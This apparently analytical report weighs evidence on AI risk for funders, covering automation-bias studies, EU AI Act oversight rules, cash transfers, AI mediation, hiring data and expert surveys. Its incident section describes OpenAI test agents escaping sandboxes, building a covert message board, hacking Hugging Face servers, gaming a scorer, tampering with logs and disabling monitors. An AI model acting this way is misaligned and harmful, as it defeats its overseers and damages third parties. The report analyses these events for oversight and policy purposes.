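In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking who felt unsure would not have revealed most of the bad code.

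Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but careful review seems to take up much of the time that a firm hopes to save by using agents.

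Participants were more careful after a failure they could see, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These samples are very small, but if the pattern holds, a firm that wanted alert reviewers would have to plant errors often, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

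Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those who saw the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

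*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven of them read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists' own ratings were correct.

| Experience | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
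|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Rewards don't fully protect people from faulty AI advice. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant that was secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, according to PsyPost, people without the assistant solved about 46% of the puzzles. Accuracy rose to 71% when the assistant was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. People who had opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong answers. In a later experiment, payment and feedback changed overall performance, but faulty advice still reduced accuracy.

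These figures also show why a firm would use the assistant anyway. It adds 25 percentage points when it is right and costs 15 when it is wrong, so if it is wrong a share *e* of the time, people break even when

25 × (1 − *e*) = 15 × *e*, or *e* = 62.5%.

Any assistant that is wrong less often than that improves the average, even while its users accept most of its mistakes.

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise criticizes controlled studies of oversight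 for mostly using artificial tasks. The physicians and radiologists were at least experts doing something close to their work, but no patient's health depended on their answers, and real reviewers may well be more careful.

Reviewers can also fail by overruling AI in the wrong places. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Some decided alone. Others had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them which kind they had. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. With either AI, they chose the applicant it clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, although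 most would have earned more by always following its advice.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Under the institutional model, this attitude may be a worse problem than inattention, because a reviewer who puts the employer first could understand that the firm is handing its decisions to AI and still approve each step.

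### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article also requires measures that help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces the article's wording.

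Article 14 does not apply yet. Its main starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed it. The law firm Steptoe explains that the delay covers the whole set of requirements for high-risk systems. Systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028.

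The experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. The Pakistani physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and Gaudeul and colleagues told their participants that one of the systems might lead them to discriminate. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on developers and not adequately addressing how the design of systems and the circumstances of their use cause the bias. If an employer gives a reviewer 40 seconds per case, a warning from the developer can't fix the problem.

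Warnings about particular cases have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had made the advice wrong in three cases. One group also saw the system's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers calculated from three other AI systems. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. A more serious limitation is that the physicians relied on ratings from three more AI systems to decide when to doubt the first, which would not help with errors that all four share.

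Better displays may not make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Another option is a second reviewer. For AI systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The benefit depends on whether the two miss the same errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% of the time in the hardest. If those two kinds of defect were equally common, a single reviewer would miss 58.5% of them. Two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would both miss

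0.585 × 0.585 ≈ 34%.

But the hard defect is hard for both of them, so they would actually both miss

(0.25² + 0.92²) / 2 ≈ 45%.

Engineers call this correlated failure, when several protections fail at once for the same reason. A second reviewer still helps, but doubles the cost and reduces the miss rate for the hard defect only from 92% to about 85%.

Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the pump maker, because buying steel isn't one of the high-risk uses. The article's purpose is also narrower than the institutional model requires. A ministry might protect everyone's health, safety and rights, and have officials who understand automation bias, even though none of them could run the ministry without AI.

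### A thousand dollars a month

Cash support has a stronger record than human review, though it addresses a different problem. According to University of Chicago Urban Labs, the non-profit OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month to each of 1,000 randomly chosen people in Illinois and Texas from November 2020 to October 2023, and $50 a month to each of 2,000 people in a control group. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty level, according to the US government's Pathways to Work database. OpenResearch excluded households in which anyone received certain federal disability payments or lived in publicly subsidised housing. The Observer reported that the study cost $60 million, of which Sam Altman contributed $14 million.

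Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, used surveys, administrative records and data from a phone app to measure how the payments affected work. Recipients worked an average of one to two hours less per week than the control group.

Recipients spent much of the money on essentials and had more freedom in their decisions about work and housing. OpenResearch, quoted in Futurism, found that stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell significantly in the first year, but that these effects faded in the second and third. It also concluded that cash alone can't solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

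The study supports cash as a way to help poor people in an economy that still needs workers. It can't show what would happen if wages disappeared for everyone. The recipients could still look for jobs, and they knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them a good reason to stay employed. For most of them, the money supplemented other income. The study also began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when neither the job market nor government support was normal.

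A thousand recipients spread over two large states are also too few to affect rents, prices or taxes. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year and would certainly affect all three. Researchers could learn something about rents and local wages by paying everyone in one town.

The political effects of redistribution would be much harder to study. Under the institutional model, the risk is that people would come to rely on a government that no longer needed them. OpenResearch's recipients relied on donors who had promised three years of payments, and their government still needed their work and taxes. Experimenters can't ethically take away a whole country's wages to test whether its parliament would keep supporting people, so the evidence will have to come mostly from history.

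According to The Observer, Altman said in April 2026 that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly, because fixed payments might be insufficient as AI changes the labour market. He has suggested giving everyone a share of an AI system's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate. This would give people an asset instead of fixed payments, but it has not been tested in a comparable trial.

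### Deciding together with an AI mediator

The best-known experiments on institutional design used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps a group with different opinions find a statement they can accept. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how it worked in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. Groups of four or five people took about 15 minutes over each question:

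1. Each person wrote an opinion.
2. The machine drafted four possible group statements, and the participants ranked them.
3. Each person criticised the winning statement.
4. The machine drafted four revised statements, and the participants chose again.

The assembly met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and covered nine divisive questions about British public policy.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the results of the wider project. The AI mediator was better than human mediators at helping people find common ground. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort they had put in. Groups were less divided afterwards. The virtual assembly confirmed the main findings, and views on some topics shifted in the same direction across groups.

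*Agora* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a teaching tool that lets people practise finding consensus among AI characters based on real people's recorded views. In a randomised test with 44 students, those who used the full version reported getting better at seeing other perspectives, and their consensus statements took more account of those perspectives. The results are encouraging but preliminary, since they rely partly on students' ratings of themselves.

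*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which reviews experiments and real deployments, argues that AI should support people's reasoning but leave the conclusions to them. That is a sensible goal, but the Habermas Machine shows how hard it is to support people's reasoning without shaping their conclusions. Participants made every choice from options the machine had written, which creates a danger of agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux at RAND would recognise. Participants could object through critiques, which is a safeguard, but after receiving the critiques the machine tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. Some people would welcome that and others wouldn't, but no participant had voted for it. Human chairs tilt discussions too, but a single AI system could run every assembly in a country, which no human chair could do.

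The virtual assembly also left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that real citizens' assemblies usually include, and no government had to act on its conclusions. The experiments therefore support using AI mediation to help small groups agree, but they can't show whether a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would act on their agreements.

### Where the next experiments should go

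On this evidence, a funder should be wary of campaigns for more laws that only require a person to approve or reject what AI has produced. This kind of review works worst when the AI is good enough that people stop looking for its mistakes. Dividing tasks, planting errors and warning reviewers about particular cases are more promising, but researchers need to test them over months in real workplaces, where reviewers get bored and employers want the work done quickly.

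In the invented budget example, the next $10 million does as much good on institutional work as on agentic work if each doubling of institutional spending removes about 0.28% of the danger. That is a small reduction, but no experiment so far can show whether institutional work achieves it, because none has measured whether people keep the ability to govern an institution that could run without them.

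A company with 40 branches could run a modest version of that test. Buyers at 20 randomly chosen branches would negotiate a tenth of their contracts without AI, while agents would handle all contracts at the other 20. After two years, the company would switch the agents off everywhere for a week and compare how well the two groups coped. The result would cover only one kind of work in one company, but it would show whether practice preserves people's ability to take decisions back from AI, and how much that practice costs.

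## Incidents and economic data from AI in use

Firms and laboratories already use AI agents without waiting for such trials, and this use produces two main kinds of evidence: incident reports and job statistics. This evidence can help a funder choose between the agentic and institutional models only where their predictions differ.

If the agentic model is right, AI systems should sometimes seize access or hide their actions without being told to, and get better at it as they become more capable. It would count against this model if very capable agents worked unsupervised for several years and stayed within bounds. Under the institutional model, most systems should obey, while organisations drop checks that slow them down and hire fewer people into jobs where staff learn to make decisions. That model would look weaker if firms kept people who could overrule AI, and those people used that power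 even when it lost the firm business.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. Hundreds of agents got around those limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the episode to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal server. The server gradually became a message board. Agents also used the server to reach the internet, and by late May an internal team had seen some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff traced the alert to agents using the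 board, but decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

Over the following days, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data had been affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later.

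Three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous AI behaviour, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had at first thought the agents wanted the answers to the test. According to Forlini, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had learned within hours how to produce the answers without properly solving the problems. They spent most of their later effort trying to convince the scorer that they had solved them honestly, and they also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

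This effort gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorisation.

### OpenAI's response and California's suit

OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also tightened its rules for staff, who should now pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false.

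On 3 September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised cybersecurity tools, training and support for organisations that protect critical services. Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI unveiled Astra, its most capable model yet, the same day and said that the model can at times try to evade human monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations assess its systems from inside its laboratories.

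The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the known incidents. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties, but no court has yet tested the allegations.

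In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This objection is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked real targets during tests. But if every leading developer has this problem, that is also a reason to regulate all of them.

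The suit is weak evidence against one part of the institutional model. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will stop serving their citizens once state income comes from AI. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in the industry, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. The state sued despite this benefit, but its government still depends on voters and many other taxpayers, so the suit does not show how a state would act without that dependence.

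### Two readings of the same breach

A supporter of alignment research could argue that the agents caused the breach, since nobody told them to attack Hugging Face and their training may have made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that during one training run agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and sometimes earned rewards for it. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. On this view, money should go to teaching agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

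A supporter of institutional reform can answer that OpenAI already had much of what it needed. It monitored many other training runs by checking the agents' written reasoning, but it hadn't applied those monitors to this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It later found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. Staff had also seen warning signs weeks before the breach. On this reading, the most useful changes would be a clear duty to stop a test, protection for whoever stops it, and checks by an outside body.

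Both readings identify a cause of the breach. The missing monitors would have done no harm if the agents had kept to their task, and those agents would not have reached Hugging Face in July if staff had ended the tests on 27 June. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the breach was due to misalignment. A funder should ask which cause would be cheaper to remove next time. Here that was probably the organisational one, because OpenAI already owned the tools.

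That answer may not hold for long, because a rule that makes a company switch on its monitors achieves less if the agents can switch them off. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

The breach is better evidence for institutional reform than for the institutional model. Every agent obeys in the institutional story about the pump maker, but hundreds of agents disobeyed in this case. The case supports only the step in that story where an organisation in a hurry leaves out its checks. California alleges that OpenAI was in a hurry, while OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards to find out what its systems could do, which was also the UK institute's reason in its July test.

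The case supports the agentic model somewhat more than that test did. The agents pursued their plans for days and divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to collect access for the group. But the effort still began with a test OpenAI had set, and the agents hid their actions mainly to fool its scorer. Nobody has shown that they had a lasting goal of their own.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

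The institutional model predicts that firms will need fewer people. Most studies of this question rank occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up, and then compare jobs at the top and bottom of the ranking.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to follow the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

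The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris studied hiring in more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 20.8 percentage points more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. For people over 50, the difference was 3.8 points.

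Statistics Canada found in its labour force surveys that hiring of young people weakened across the economy, and more so in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

| Country | Measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
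| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15–29, six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The Canadian figures don't refute the other two studies, because they measure something else and include teenagers, many of whom have casual jobs. But they show that young people can have trouble finding work for reasons that have little to do with AI. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, mentions US tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth. Mehdi also warns against blaming AI for the fall in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding, since firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

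Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about the cause too. The gap they found shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. But the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

In principle, comparing firms by how much they use AI should get closer to the cause. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that the French researchers compared about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which used AI intensively. Compared with the rest, the intensive users had a weaker record of hiring young people but no statistically significant fall in total employment. However, the researchers had data on firms' AI use only for early 2026, long after the gap in hiring had opened.

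Whether experience protects workers is also disputed. A study of French job vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs found a similar shortfall in vacancies at every level of experience, including jobs that require more than four years. Study co-author Aurélien Duthoit says in IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) that firms can adjust quietly by postponing recruitment or not replacing people who leave.

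Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, though not everywhere. They don't yet support the claim that economies are ceasing to need people. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, and adds that some firms use AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted for other reasons.

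### What payrolls leave out

Job statistics also provide very little information about who makes decisions. Suppose two pump makers each cut their purchasing staff from ten to eight. At one, the remaining buyers still negotiate every large contract and use AI for the paperwork, while at the other they sign whatever AI agents propose. Payroll records would show the same cut at both firms. A third firm might keep all ten buyers but let AI agents make every decision, and its payroll records would show no change.

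Figures on how often people overrule AI at work would help more, but few exist outside laboratory experiments. The closest evidence from real work is a handful of decisions at OpenAI, such as the one on 27 June. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes another case from the complaint, in which an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that account is correct and the alert counted as severe, the company missed its new 30-minute limit within a month of announcing it. But a few cases from one company can't give a rate, and lawyers chose this one because it looked bad.

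A loss of expertise can also take years to show up in total employment. A profession that hires ten beginners a year, each of whom stays for 40 years, has 400 people. If it starts hiring eight a year, it will still have 380 people after a decade, only 5% fewer. But the group hired in that decade, which should supply its next senior staff, will be 20% smaller. The shortage of people able to take decisions back from AI would come even later.

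### What incident counts leave out

According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported 27 by the time the state sued. The larger figure is hard to interpret. As IBTimes UK points out, it does not mean 80 successful attacks, and nobody outside the company knows how many test runs it came from.

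A count also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, has a single entry, based on 12 reports, for the Hugging Face breach. An engineer could just as reasonably count the breach by agent, for a total of 700, or by server, for a total of 41.

Trends are even less reliable, because the number of reported incidents is roughly

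actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year, and developers detect 30% of them and disclose 30% of those they detect. The public hears of nine. The next year only 50 happen, but better monitoring raises detection to 90% and a new law raises disclosure to 60%, so the public hears of 27. The public count has tripled although the number of incidents has halved. A lawsuit could reduce the public count if it made companies' lawyers more reluctant to disclose incidents.

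Incident records are also biased towards the agentic model. A break-in has a date, a victim and usually someone who wants to report it. When managers let agents make larger purchases without approval, nobody files a report, because nothing has gone wrong.

A record with few incidents would also be weak evidence about the risk, because a misaligned system might be waiting to act. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot that might be the last. Institutional losses may stay hidden because each step is legal and saves money.

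### Measurements that could separate the models

Evidence helps a funder when it is much more likely if a danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a funder puts the chance that the institutional danger is real at 10%. If it is real, junior hiring has a 90% chance of falling. If it isn't, ordinary automation still gives a 70% chance of the same fall. Seeing the fall should then raise the funder's estimate only to

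(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

Suppose most large firms fail a drill in which they must work for a week without their AI agents. If this result has a 60% chance when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it isn't, the estimated probability of the danger would rise to 40%. If most firms passed, it would fall to about 5%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why one good measurement of who can still make decisions without agents may be more useful than many more studies of hiring.

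Some of that measurement could be cheap because the Banque de France already asks firms about AI. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, in which two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees reported using generative AI. The Bank could add two questions: how large a purchase or payment an AI system can make without a person's approval, and when staff last did the same work without AI. Combined with the Bank's hiring data, the answers would show whether firms that hire fewer beginners are also handing decisions to AI. Firms could also log overrides and review times, as Boudreaux of RAND suggests, and plant errors to see how many their reviewers miss.

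For the agentic model, a useful incident report would state how many comparable runs there were, how the company discovered the problem, and how long people took to stop it. Companies should also report near misses and all use the same definitions. A regulator would probably have to require such reporting, because a company that reports more fully than its rivals looks more dangerous.

The causes of serious incidents need deeper study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and check whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorised messages resulted from training them to work in teams. A developer could train a small model without that material and see whether its agents still built a message board. If they did, the tendency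 would look general, as the agentic model predicts, and if not, it would look more like a fault developers can find and fix.

Such investigations should examine the company as closely as the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out late May, when OpenAI staff first noticed the board. The investigators aimed to understand the agents' behaviour more than the staff's. Investigators studying the institutional side of the breach would ask who could have stopped the tests in May, what those people stood to lose from a delay, and whether anyone at OpenAI argued for one.

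## What experts recommend and what funders pay for

Few funders can judge every proposal for outside investigations, realistic tests and drills without AI, so many rely partly on expert opinion and on what other funders already support. Both are useful, but researchers have mostly surveyed people who already work on AI risk, and spending records cover some kinds of work far better than others.

### Which catastrophe researchers expect

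Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers, mostly at AI safety and governance organisations, which scenarios they found most likely. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%. They answered in August 2020. Each had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then divide the probability among these causes:

- A single hostile AI system quickly became able to take over the world.
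- Many AI systems that had learned to seek influence failed catastrophically (Christiano's "bang").
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure, and people permanently lost some of their influence (his "whimper").
- AI contributed to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "something else". Individual respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be of the odds for a fair die).

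The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI, a combined probability of 50%. No scenario represented the institutional model. Christiano's whimper comes closest, but its AI systems have the wrong goals, and Critch published his production-web story only after the researchers had answered. Respondents who feared obedient AI under fierce competition had to choose "something else", and the published results don't show how many did.

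Clarke told one reader that it was probably unreasonable to conclude from these probabilities that work on cooperation was only half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke's reasons were that the respondents were so unsure, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation could make both war and misalignment less likely. In the comments on another copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of the researchers added that the team had asked only what might go wrong, and that somebody else could ask what to do about it.

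### What $10 million could buy

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a question closer to the one funders face. Their survey, done for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covered 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. For each area they knew, experts rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5: that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score, out of a possible 25, is the product of its two average ratings.

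| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as AI models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |

Nine of the 15 most promising areas involved evaluation, detection or monitoring, which fits the priorities of the agentic model. But O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and only 53 rated any areas, so many averages depend on only a few people's ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place. Another 29 areas received too few ratings to rank.

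The experts thought some security work was very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger programmes over several years. If they are right, a funder who assumes smoothly diminishing returns will overestimate what early grants can achieve and may underestimate later ones.

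The survey deliberately excluded governance and social research to keep to one kind of work. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, only one worked mainly for a government, and 7% gave public policy or governance as their main expertise. The ratings can therefore help a funder divide a technical budget among projects, but not decide how large that budget should be.

### Both kinds of danger in one questionnaire

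*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts. Many still saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but more disagreed with such traditional views than the interviewers had expected.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, participants could read each other's anonymous answers and reasons and revise their own, a procedure known as the Delphi method. Participants estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies carried on as before, and then if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Experts rated only the risks they knew about.

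| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to build or use AI) | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

A "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than people permanently losing control of society. The estimates are therefore much higher than they would be for an existential catastrophe.

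Precautions cut the estimate for racing by more than half and the estimate for misaligned AI by nearly half, but the estimate for power centralisation by only about 40%. All three risks started at about the same level, so the difference can't be explained by Saeri and colleagues' point that a risk with a high starting estimate has more room to fall. Perhaps the experts thought power centralisation was harder to reduce by modest means. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

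If so, institutional work is either less tractable than alignment or needs stronger measures than the experts had in mind. But the evidence for this is weak, because each expert could imagine different precautions, different people rated different risks, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how well any particular measure would work.

Power centralisation also differs from gradual disempowerment. The category closest to the pump maker's story was loss of human agency, which includes delegating key decisions to AI, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 5% to 10% with precautions in place. Five years may be too short for that danger to develop. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their scale of harm may make sudden security disasters easier to imagine than gradual social change.

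The sample also has limits. The team could track responses to 826 of its invitations, and only 20% of those invitees took part. Others volunteered through a public form, and they may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. Most of the experts (79%) came from Europe or North America.

### What safety leaders would change

In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on existential risk asked attendees whether the community should spend more or less on each danger. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them publicly. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

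The second average combines two groups that disagreed. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. Attendees could also choose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked near the top. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, with 15% choosing it.

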